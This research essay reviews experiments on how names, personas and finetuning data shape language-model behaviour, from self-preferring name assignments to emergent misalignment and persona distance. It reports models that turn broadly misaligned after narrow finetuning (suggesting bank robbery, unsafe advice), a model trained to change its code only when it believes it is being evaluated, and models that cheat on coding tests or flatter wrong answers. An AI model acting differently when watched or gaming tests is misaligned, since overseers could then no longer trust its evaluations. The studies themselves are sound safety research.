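One defence of human-centred words is that they help researchers predict what models will do. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behaviour learned under a system prompt spreads less the farther that prompt is from the default persona. This held across four behaviours and two models, and changing the distance changed the spread. A critic could redescribe the distance as how much internal states differ, but researchers would still be using the idea of a default persona to identify the state to measure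 from.

Human psychology has been a weaker guide to how models generalize. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, finetuned three models to show each of 24 traits and measured the effects on the others. They had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the known correlations between similar traits in people, and used these to forecast the effects. The forecasts correlated with the results at 0.32. A forecast based only on the average effect of training the same model on other traits reached 0.58, even though it ignored which trait the researchers were training. The best forecasts, at 0.71, used results from the same training on other models.

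Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from a complete explanation. The forecast that ignored the trained trait did well, which suggests that much of the spread is a general side effect of finetuning. But the comparison is a little unfair to the forecast based on human traits, because the better forecasts required dozens of finetuning experiments, whereas the correlations between human traits were available before anyone had trained a model.

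## What a name does when only the name changes

In finetuning, it is hard to separate a label's effect from the effect of everything else in the training examples. With a prompt, researchers can run the same model twice, changing only a name, and attribute any consistent difference in its answers to that change.

A name in a prompt can do at least three things. It can point to stored facts, as "Paris" does. It can call up a stereotype, which is probably why GPT-4o put a girl called Coral by the sea. It can also refer to the model itself, as it does after the words "You are." Looking up facts under a name is ordinary reading, whereas nominal realism would require the name to have an effect that the facts don't justify. A familiar name such as "Gemini" can do all three at once, so some of the most useful experiments use made-up names.

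### Sorting good and bad words

Lehr and colleagues gave models a list of 16 words, eight good ones such as "love" and "peace" and eight bad ones such as "hate" and "failure." After each word, the model had to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini," and was asked not to answer randomly. The score for GPT over Gemini is the share of words that the model sorted in GPT's favour, by giving GPT a good word or Gemini a bad one. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means that GPT got all the good words and none of the bad ones. "Preference" here means only this score.

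On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names, with scores from 0.867 to 0.984. Claude sometimes assigned every word to its own name, including the bad ones, and wrote that it was reluctant to attach bad words to a competitor. The researchers left these answers out, but including them did not change the overall pattern.

The preference disappeared when they ran GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programmers use. Over 240 runs, it scored 0.527 for GPT over Gemini, about what chance would produce. The websites add a system prompt that gives the model its name, and the API does not. Without that prompt, GPT-4o was poor at identifying itself. When the researchers asked it which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.

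Lehr and colleagues supplied the name themselves by adding one sentence to the system prompt, such as "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google." They repeated the task with true and false names. The table shows the scores for each model's real name over the other name. The other names include an invented one, Kingo.

| Model | Names compared | Prompt gave its real name | Prompt gave the other name |
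|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Kingo | 0.923 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Kingo | 0.915 | 0.055 |

The preference followed the name in the prompt in every case but one. When Gemini was told it was ChatGPT, it lost its preference for Gemini but did not develop a clear preference for GPT.

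A second version of the task replaced the good and bad words with words such as "I" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs," to measure which name the model associated with itself. When the prompt called Gemini "Claude," its score for associating "Gemini" rather than "Claude" with itself fell to 0.043. When the prompt called it "ChatGPT," the corresponding score fell only to 0.444, so it associated itself about equally with the two names. That may be why its preference did not reverse under the name "ChatGPT."

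### What Kingo shows

The sentence "You are Kingo, a large language model trained by Ramp AI" was enough to make GPT-4o give Kingo nearly all the good words. No such model exists, so this preference can't have come from praise in the training text, which might explain why a model favours Gemini after reading "You are Gemini Flash." Kingo's advantage came from the words "You are," which would presumably have worked with any name.

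This sentence also mentions Kingo but not GPT, so a model might favour Kingo only because it has just read that name. A prompt that says Kingo is a large language model, without telling the model that it is Kingo, would control for this. In a later version of their paper, which covers eight models and about 41,000 queries, Lehr and colleagues report that priming, the effect of having recently encountered a word, does not explain the preferences.

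Lehr and colleagues conclude that models have a general association between "me" and "good." They call the result self-love, though they stress that it doesn't imply sentience. On the inference view, the result could instead come from a pattern in ordinary text, where someone who introduces himself as a product's representative usually speaks well of it. A model that has learned this pattern could predict that an assistant called Kingo would favour Kingo, just as it could predict that a Ford salesman would favour Ford.

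An experiment could separate these explanations by moving the name into a story in which a character called Maria works for Kingo and sorts the words. If the model gives Kingo the good words just as reliably, it is probably predicting how people talk about their own side. If the effect is much larger when the model itself is Kingo, Lehr and colleagues' explanation becomes more likely.

Either way, Kingo is a poor example of nominal realism. The name had no properties to bring into the conversation, and it doesn't resemble love or peace. It was also reasonable for GPT-4o to accept the name because, unlike the students with the bottles, it had little other information.

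A better comparison would use a model that can identify its own model family. Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models which version of Claude, Gemini or GPT they were, and the models named the right family in 319 of 320 trials, even without a system prompt. For such a model, "You are Kingo" contradicts an identity it could otherwise report.

The task may also exaggerate the preference. The model has to assign the word "love" to either GPT or Kingo with no good reason to pick one over the other, and it may not choose at random. As with Boyer's glass labeled "vomit," a very small bias may be enough to decide the choice, and if the same bias decides all 16 words, the score will be close to 1.

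### Companies, executives and medical chatbots

The preference extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o scored 0.979 for OpenAI over Google when the prompt called it ChatGPT and 0.100 when the prompt called it Gemini. Gemini's score for Google over OpenAI fell from 0.852 to 0.440 when the prompt called it ChatGPT.

This seems similar to the apartment that people liked less because a murderer owned it, since the company also gains or loses through its connection with something else. But the prompts in these experiments stated the connection, so the model didn't have to make it. The sentence that named Google or OpenAI as the company that trained the model also contained the words "You are."

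The assigned name had much less effect on scores for the chief executives, whom the prompts did not mention. Even under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, with a score of 0.380 for Altman, compared with 0.090 under the name Gemini. The Gemini model's score for Pichai over Altman barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.949. The models seem to have already had associations with these men, which the assigned name changed little.

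Lehr and colleagues then tested whether the name affected the models' advice. The models rated a job applicant who praised one AI model and called the other overrated, a proposal for security software built on one of the models, and a hospital chatbot built on one of them. They answered four questions about each on seven-point scales.

When named ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the hospital chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When named Gemini, it rated the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. The second gap, just over half a point, was the largest in any of the applied tests. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name. They showed no clear preference in three and favoured the rival in one.

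The median gap was about 0.15 points. That could still matter to a company choosing between two similar products, but it is far from the near-total preferences in the word task. People also showed less magical thinking about a murderer's sweater when they answered in money, although the models had nothing to lose by their answers. A simpler explanation for the small gap is that the job applicant had a degree and two years' experience, so the models had more than the name to judge by.

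### A name attached to a fact

Kingo was an invented name with almost no information behind it. Berglund and colleagues had invented the name Pangolin two years earlier, but their training text said that Pangolin answers in German. In Marks and colleagues' summary of the result, a model told to respond as Pangolin does so in German.

That is true of some tests, but German was one of the hardest of the seven tasks. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on each task with the standard prompt. Its training also included worked examples from three other chatbots, but none from these seven.

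| Chatbot | What the training text said it did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Gives the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

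Without the worked examples, average accuracy was 17%, compared with about 2% for an untrained model. Oddly, GPT-3 answered in German on most inputs in the harder version, which named only Pangolin's maker, but this happened with just one of the prompt wordings the researchers tried.

Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked, but they were much worse at acting on them. A name can therefore lead a model to recall a fact about how it should behave without making it behave that way. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the sugar bottles, where the students acted on a label even though they could have explained that it was meaningless.

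The description of Pangolin still had an effect that the standard test did not detect. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to one point for a positive review and ten points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model previously trained on text about Pangolin discovered the larger reward and was soon writing in German 88% of the time, while a model trained on the same text without the sentences on Pangolin never discovered it.

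The name made German easier for the first model to discover, presumably because the model tried German slightly more often under that name and the reward then reinforced it. Afterwards the model also answered in German more often under other chatbots' names, though that increase was at least ten times smaller.

Another of their experiments suggests that models don't treat everything said under a name as equally true. The training text contained conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, attributed to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, additional text confirmed one of the descriptions. When TechNews was right about 75% of these, the model gave the TechNews description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When the outlets were equally reliable, it did so for 60%. The inference view would predict this, since the same kind of statement had more influence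 when it came from a more reliable source. But the model only had to recite the descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on them were inconclusive.

Marks and colleagues describe a later result that used a real model's name. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. Type hints are notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects. After training, the model added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. It had learned both a behaviour and when to apply it from descriptions of itself, which is more than Pangolin's language required.

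Marks and colleagues think such documents work because, like finetuning examples, they are evidence about the Assistant. The failures with Pangolin don't contradict this, since they involved older models that had not been trained to follow instructions. But they show that evidence about a character is enough only if the model can also turn it into behaviour.

### Users called Ashley and Anthony

The user's name can matter as well as the model's. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* by rerunning the first messages of real chats with different stored names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had saved it.

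In one example, a user asks ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece," which can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time for a user called Anthony, but about half the time for a user called Ashley, who otherwise got early childhood education projects.

This is a stereotype, but it could also be a sound inference about what the user meant. The odds that ChatGPT chose education were about 1 to 19 for Anthony and 1 to 1 for Ashley, so changing the name multiplied them by about 19. Suppose, for illustration, that women make up 95% of the people who study early childhood education (19 women for every man) and 20% of those who study electrical engineering (1 woman for every 4 men). If the names reliably indicated gender, then by Bayes' rule, changing Anthony to Ashley should multiply the odds by 76. ChatGPT's odds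 shifted less than these figures would justify.

An engineer called Ashley may still dislike the answer, and many of the people who rated the answers considered the difference a harmful stereotype. But a large effect isn't evidence that a model has mistaken resemblance for probability. To show that, researchers would need a case where a name suggests something that isn't more common among people with that name.

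Most requests are less ambiguous, and the name made little difference to the answers. To measure harmful stereotypes, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers without showing it which name had produced each answer. They subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, because chance alone will sometimes give a woman the education answer and a man the engineering one. For GPT-4o mini, the resulting rate of harmful gender stereotypes averaged well under 1% in each of nine subject areas. It was highest for tasks such as writing stories, where the request leaves the most undecided.

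The style of the answers also differed slightly. Answers for female names used more general, everyday language than answers for male names in 53% of comparisons, and more technical vocabulary in 47%, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o on features like simple language, so these differences are uncertain. The quality of the answers, including their accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly.

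These experiments changed only the name, so they can test what a label does. They provide little evidence about how ChatGPT treats men and women overall, because real users also differ in what they ask and how they write.

### Calling a model an expert

Users often begin a prompt with "You are an experienced cardiologist," hoping for a better answer. If a name carried the properties of the thing it names, this sentence would make the model better at cardiology.

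In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,140 questions covering 38 kinds of expert. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a simple expert label, and with more detailed descriptions of an expert chosen by two automatic methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

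| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Simple expert label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role, first method | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |
| Detailed role, second method | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

With the simple label, the answers sounded more expert and were harder to follow, but they were no more accurate. The detailed roles strengthened both effects and slightly lowered accuracy. They also made the answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. This helped somewhat with requests for medical or psychological advice, where people may want caution, but hurt when the user wanted an explanation.

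Claude Haiku scored the answers, so "accuracy" here means how accurate it judged them to be. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) instead used a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with fixed correct answers. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model without a persona correctly worked out the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Told to act as a mathematics expert, the same model claimed that nine outcomes add up to less than 3, when only a double one does.

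The rise in depth fits both the likeness view and the inference view, because experts do write in more depth. But experts should also be more accurate than other people, so neither view explains the fall in accuracy, whether the model is imitating how experts sound or working out what one would say. Even if the label couldn't add to the model's knowledge, accuracy should at worst have stayed the same.

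Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This side effect would be unrelated to the meaning of "expert." In their results for two models trained on another model's written reasoning, almost any persona improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert gave little or no advantage over a random one. Here too, the content of the persona seems to have mattered less than the presence of extra text.

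Labels can still change behaviour in ways that matter. When Hu and colleagues gave a model a long description of itself as a safety monitor, the share of harmful requests it refused on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A label can make a model refuse more often, even though it can't give the model more knowledge of cardiology. But the long description contained more than a name, and the shortest version raised refusals by only half as much.

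### Fifty-seven attributes

If a label's effect came mainly from stereotypes in the training text, models should respond to labels similarly, because they learn from much of the same text. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the effect carries over from one model to another. They used 57 attributes of an imagined person, including demographic details, values and daily habits, and seven families of open models with seven to nine billion weights.

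One experiment measured how far changing a single attribute of a persona, such as whether the person liked taking risks, moved each model toward one of two answers to a question, before and after finetuning. If finetuning simply made a model more responsive to personas, multiplying all the earlier effects by the same number would predict the later ones.

Finetuning changed some effects more than others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of finetuning strengthened the effect of the attribute in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank for all three question types. Using a separate multiplier for each combination predicted answers to new questions better than using one multiplier for all of them. The improvement was clear but modest in OLMo-3 (about 3 percentage points) and Qwen2.5 (about 1 point), and smaller or less certain in the other models.

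These patterns of multipliers did not transfer well between models. Zhou and colleagues used each model's pattern to predict the effects in each of the others, adjusting only the pattern's overall strength. In 40 of the 42 cases, the predictions were worse than those made with a single multiplier. When a second adjustment was allowed, they were neither significantly worse nor significantly better.

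This is evidence that the details of training matter, since the models reacted differently to the same descriptions of the same people. The changes that finetuning made to each attribute's effect did not transfer between models. But when Zhou and colleagues predicted one model's effects directly from another's, they could typically account for 47% of the squared size of the effects, compared with 62% to 79% when they used the same model's effects before finetuning. So the models seem to share many associations with these attributes, but a substantial part of each model's associations is its own.

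Rewording the prompt could disrupt the pattern even within one model. The multipliers for two wordings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because their averages were similar. Once the researchers removed that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Results from a single wording therefore need some caution, including those of Lehr and colleagues, who used the same sentence pattern for all their false names, including Kingo. With true names, at least, the preference also appeared on the public websites, where Claude's prompt introduced it in the third person, as "the assistant."

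## What predicts how far a trained trait spreads

A name in a prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, but a trait learned in finetuning can appear in any conversation. The other behaviours that appear with the trait would support the likeness view if they are similar in meaning to the trained behaviour, and the inference view if they go with it in text about people. If the spread depends mostly on technical details of the training, it is more likely to be a by-product of changing weights.

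### From insecure code to bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the result depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

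A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so learning to write code wasn't the cause. A model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. This second result is a problem for a simple version of the likeness view, because that code was insecure too.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

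The subject of the bad advice made little difference to the amount of misalignment, although both the likeness view and the inference view predict less from mathematics. A wrong answer in mathematics resembles harm less than dangerous medical advice does, and it is easier to explain as ignorance. Wang and colleagues suspect that how they generated the data matters more than the subject. GPT-4o wrote all of the bad advice, which may have given it a common tone.

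Emergent misalignment is also less common than its fame suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they finetuned 12 open models on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible.

The misalignment also appeared late. By the eighth of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task but was not measurably more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. The model had seen about 1,000 examples by then, whereas two flaws were enough to make malice the leading explanation in the Bayesian example. Training changes weights gradually, so an inference might take time to show up in behaviour, but the weights had already changed enough for the model to write insecure code.

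*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports in its abstract that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This may explain why a model doesn't stop at the narrow task, since further training could push it towards general misalignment. The explanation doesn't require the model to judge who is speaking, although a malicious character could be the reason the general solution is efficient.

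Spread also depends on how much the test resembles the training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of insecure code and examples of good assistant behaviour. The model then seemed aligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and it gave more of them when the mix contained more insecure code. Coding prompts resemble the training examples in meaning, but they also appear alongside code in ordinary text, so this result doesn't separate the effect of likeness from that of co-occurrence.

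### Odd tastes and crude language

Training data that is merely distasteful can still cause some misalignment. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original research. Finetuning on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect.

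Liking unpopular music is not evidence of wanting to harm anyone. The result therefore looks like the mistake Shweder described, which here would mean assuming that bad taste and bad character go together because both are bad. But Woodruff chose these tastes because already misaligned models tended to express them, so they were not a random sample of unpopular tastes.

A reader of Woodruff's post suggested that the model might have picked up on a provocative character. Someone who smirks while naming an unpopular band is trying to get a reaction, while someone who is embarrassed to name it probably just likes the band. The reader proposed training a model to express the same tastes sheepishly. If this caused less misalignment, the effect would depend on what the answers imply about the speaker, not on the tastes themselves.

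Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, finetuned a small OpenAI model on 200 harmless answers about excrement. In one example, a user asks what to buy for a new cat, and the assistant recommends a litter box. The finetuned model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging users to mix household cleaning products. It gave harmful answers more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

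Bostock acknowledged a flaw in this comparison. The crude answers were about twice as surprising to the model as the ordinary ones at the start of training, so training had to change the model more. On the by-product view, that difference alone might explain the result. But *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, by another author, rewrote the answers in mystical language, such as "The farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth." These answers were even more surprising to the model, yet it gave fewer harmful responses after training on them. One reader doubted that the model had learned the crude theme at all. Even so, a large change produced little misalignment, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

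*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a small Llama model that an independent researcher finetuned on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swear words. When offered a wish, the model once asked, with a lot of swearing, for the FBI's complete file on the rock band the Doors. An automated grader gave this answer the worst possible alignment score, even though it was instructed to ignore profanity. The researcher read the 75 lowest-rated answers and considered only a minority clearly malicious.

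This is the scoring problem that Romer and Revelle's argument raised. Reading the answers gave a different picture, in which the model was more like a person who swears a lot than a cartoon villain. That favours co-occurrence over a general association between bad things as the explanation, although the evidence is one person's reading of one small model. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also reports a check of answers by hand, which found only trace misalignment after finetuning on finance and fiction.

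### Economics and turning right

Political views are a better test because they often go together without being similar in meaning. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions answered in dry academic prose. One set of answers leaned right, for example by emphasizing free markets, and another leaned left. The instructions for generating the answers ruled out any mention of parties or politicians.

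The finetuned models' answers shifted in the same direction on distant subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on everyday ones such as vacation planning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed. Some answers were extreme. When Graham and colleagues asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model's answer was that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

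An opinion about taxes doesn't mean anything like an opinion about prison sentences, but people who hold one often hold the other. Co-occurrence is therefore a more natural explanation than similarity in meaning. It also fits the case of a model trained to be snobbish about classical music, which moved politically right on some subjects but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues attribute this mixture to the model sounding like a music professor.

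Not all of the change followed political lines. Graham and colleagues also asked questions designed to bring out far-left views and scored how extreme the answers were. The original model scored 0.11, the left-leaning one 0.37 and the right-leaning one 0.31. Finetuning on economics seems to have made the models more willing to give extreme answers in general. This is easier to explain as a side effect than as an inference about a free-market economist.

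Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, as samples of how it should respond. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift elsewhere. If the examples worked only as evidence about the speaker, they should have provided that evidence in a prompt too. But five examples are less evidence than 200, so the comparison doesn't rule out inference about the speaker.

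The strangest result involves literal directions. Graham and colleagues asked the models 160 questions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, 50 times each. The table shows how often the models chose the direction associated with "right." The ranges cover three versions of the economics data, which differed in tone and in how practical their questions were.

| Choice | Before finetuning | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics |
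|---|---|---|---|
| Right over left | 45% | 47–49% | 36–38% |
| Clockwise over counterclockwise | 59% | 63–66% | 46–53% |
| Starboard over port | 47% | 58–62% | 35–47% |
| East over west | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Supporters of free markets have no obvious reason to turn right more often than other people, so the likely connection is the word "right," which names both a political position and a direction. Graham and colleagues suggest a shallow association between words, because the model's choices between east and west did not change. This is the clearest case here of a trained trait spreading the way the law of similarity describes. But the effect was mostly small, and it appeared when the model had little other basis for choosing.

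### Predicting the rate on a new topic

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a numerical pattern in how traits spread, but did not measure likeness or co-occurrence. They finetuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to agree too readily with users. Each model learned the trait on one topic, such as medicine, and the researchers measured how often it appeared on that topic and on others, such as home repairs. They repeated this with many training settings.

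The two rates don't follow a straight line when plotted as percentages, partly because neither can go above 100%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore converted each percentage to a probit score, which is its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% has a score of 0, because half of a bell curve lies below its middle. A rate of 84% has a score of 1, and a rate of 16% has a score of −1. On this scale, the relationship is roughly:

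score on the new topic = intercept + slope × score on the training topic

The table shows what this would mean with an invented intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.6.

| Rate on training topic | Score | Predicted score on new topic | Predicted rate on new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the results from all five models and fitted a separate line to each of 14 pairs of topics. Every line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). Changing the learning rate or the length of training could make a model learn the trait less well and spread it less, but the relationship between the two rates mostly stayed the same.

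The line's predictions were less reliable for a model that the researchers had left out of the fit. For these omitted models, the median R² was 0.94 for excessive agreement and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the omitted model's average every time. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

These lines can be used to predict how far a trait spreads, but they don't explain why it spreads. They show how often the same trait appears on another topic, not which other traits come with it. Earlier research on classification accuracy, which doesn't involve character, found similar lines, so they aren't evidence that the model has adopted a persona. The slopes might be more informative, and researchers could test whether human ratings of how similar two topics are predict the slopes better than counts of how often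 the same text gives bad advice on both.

How far unsafe advice spread depended heavily on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained either a model's first three layers or its last three, and the slope was lower for the last three in all ten pairs of topics. In the invented example, with a 98% rate on the training topic, halving the slope to 0.3 would reduce the rate on the new topic from 76% to 54%. In the real data, the median difference on other topics was 28 percentage points when both versions gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the training topic and at nearly the same rate.

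This is good evidence for the by-product view. Both versions learned from the same kind of examples, which gave the same information about the speaker and were equally similar to the test questions. A supporter of the inference view could reply that the inference about who is speaking happens in the model's earlier layers, so training the last few can't change it much. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, which has little to do with character. The pattern did not appear for excessive agreement, which spread about equally whichever layers they trained.

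The rates depend on the grading procedure. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs with two procedures. They found 25.4% unsafe under their own procedure and 4.3% misaligned under the stricter one from the original research on emergent misalignment. The straight-line relationship held under both, so it is more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Distance from the default persona

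In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied why a trait learned under one system prompt sometimes stays with that prompt and sometimes appears under others. They finetuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' wrong answers and cheating on coding tests. They trained each model on each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 finetuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant," various personas and a string of random text.

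For each model, they calculated how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

One model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. When the training prompt instead described a playful, nerdy mentor, the narrowness was 61.9 points, meaning the model mentioned goblins mostly under the mentor prompt.

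Before finetuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default persona. They averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without the prompt, and compared the averages. The farther a persona was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

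They tested whether distance was the cause by changing it. They first trained the model to respond to web text under the mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt, and then, as before, trained the same behaviours under the mentor prompt. The table compares this with two other kinds of preliminary training. In the last row, both personas in the preliminary training were unrelated to the mentor.

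| Preliminary training | Mentor's distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: praising wrong answers | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo answers like amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, which supports a causal role for distance. But distance wasn't the only factor. The unrelated training barely changed the mentor's distance from the default, yet narrowness for praising wrong answers still fell by 9 points. The goblin behaviour also stayed mostly with the mentor even after that distance had almost disappeared.

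Zhao and colleagues also limited how far a behaviour spread. While training a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," they penalized any change in how it answered with no system prompt. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, including under prompts it didn't cover, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. This suggests that much of the spread came from changes to the default persona.

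The more alike two personas are inside the model, the more training one affects the other. The law of similarity would predict this, but so would sensible inference, since an observer could reasonably learn more about the assistant from someone who resembles it. Ren's analysis of training steps predicts the same pattern without any inference, because a step on one example has more effect on examples that the model processes similarly. The measure of distance can't distinguish these explanations, since similarity inside a model already depends partly on co-occurrence.

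Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the content of a label matters. They finetuned a model on risky financial advice, with a different label in the system prompt each time. With the label "The session number is 849172," the model later gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time under that label and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. With a label describing the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. A session number gives no information about who is giving the advice, so a model making inferences about the speaker would have little basis for connecting the advice with that number. But the difference could also arise because the homunculus prompt changed the model's activations more.

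### An experiment with cold soup

Except for the questions about turning right, these experiments mostly used traits for which likeness and co-occurrence predict the same result, or for which neither was measured. A better experiment would use a trait for which they predict opposite results.

Finetuning a model to recommend cold dishes could test whether a trait spreads by likeness or by co-occurrence. Gazpacho, for example, is cold like winter, but people mostly eat it in summer. After finetuning, researchers could ask the model for short stories without specifying a season. More of the stories should take place in winter if the habit spreads by likeness, or in summer if it spreads by co-occurrence.

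The experiment could work as follows:

1. Before any finetuning, people rate whether each dish is closer in temperature to summer or winter. Researchers also count how often the dish appears near each season in a model's pretraining text, and keep only the dishes for which the ratings and counts disagree.
2. They finetune one copy of the model to recommend cold dishes and another to recommend hot ones. Both copies get the same questions, and none of the answers mentions weather or seasons.
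3. Each copy writes several hundred stories set in either summer or winter, and the researchers count the winter ones.

The ratings need to be about temperature because people asked only how "similar" gazpacho is to summer might think of when they eat it. The result would be:

effect = share of winter stories after cold-dish training − share after hot-dish training

The effect is the percentage of stories set in winter after the cold-dish training minus the percentage after the hot-dish training. If these were 42% and 55%, the effect would be −13 percentage points. A positive effect would be evidence for likeness, and a negative one would be evidence for co-occurrence. Subtracting removes any change that finetuning on food causes equally in both copies of the model.

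Researchers could then repeat the training using only the names of dishes, without words such as "cold" or "chilled." If winter stories became more common only when the training answers contained those words, the spread would look like semantic leakage, as it did with "right."

The same design could test character traits. Flattery sounds kind, and kindness is closer in meaning to honesty than to deceit, but flatterers in stories often deceive people. Researchers could train a model to flatter users, then check whether it became more or less willing to admit its own mistakes. They would first need to confirm, with ratings of likeness and counts of co-occurrence, that the two lead to different predictions here.

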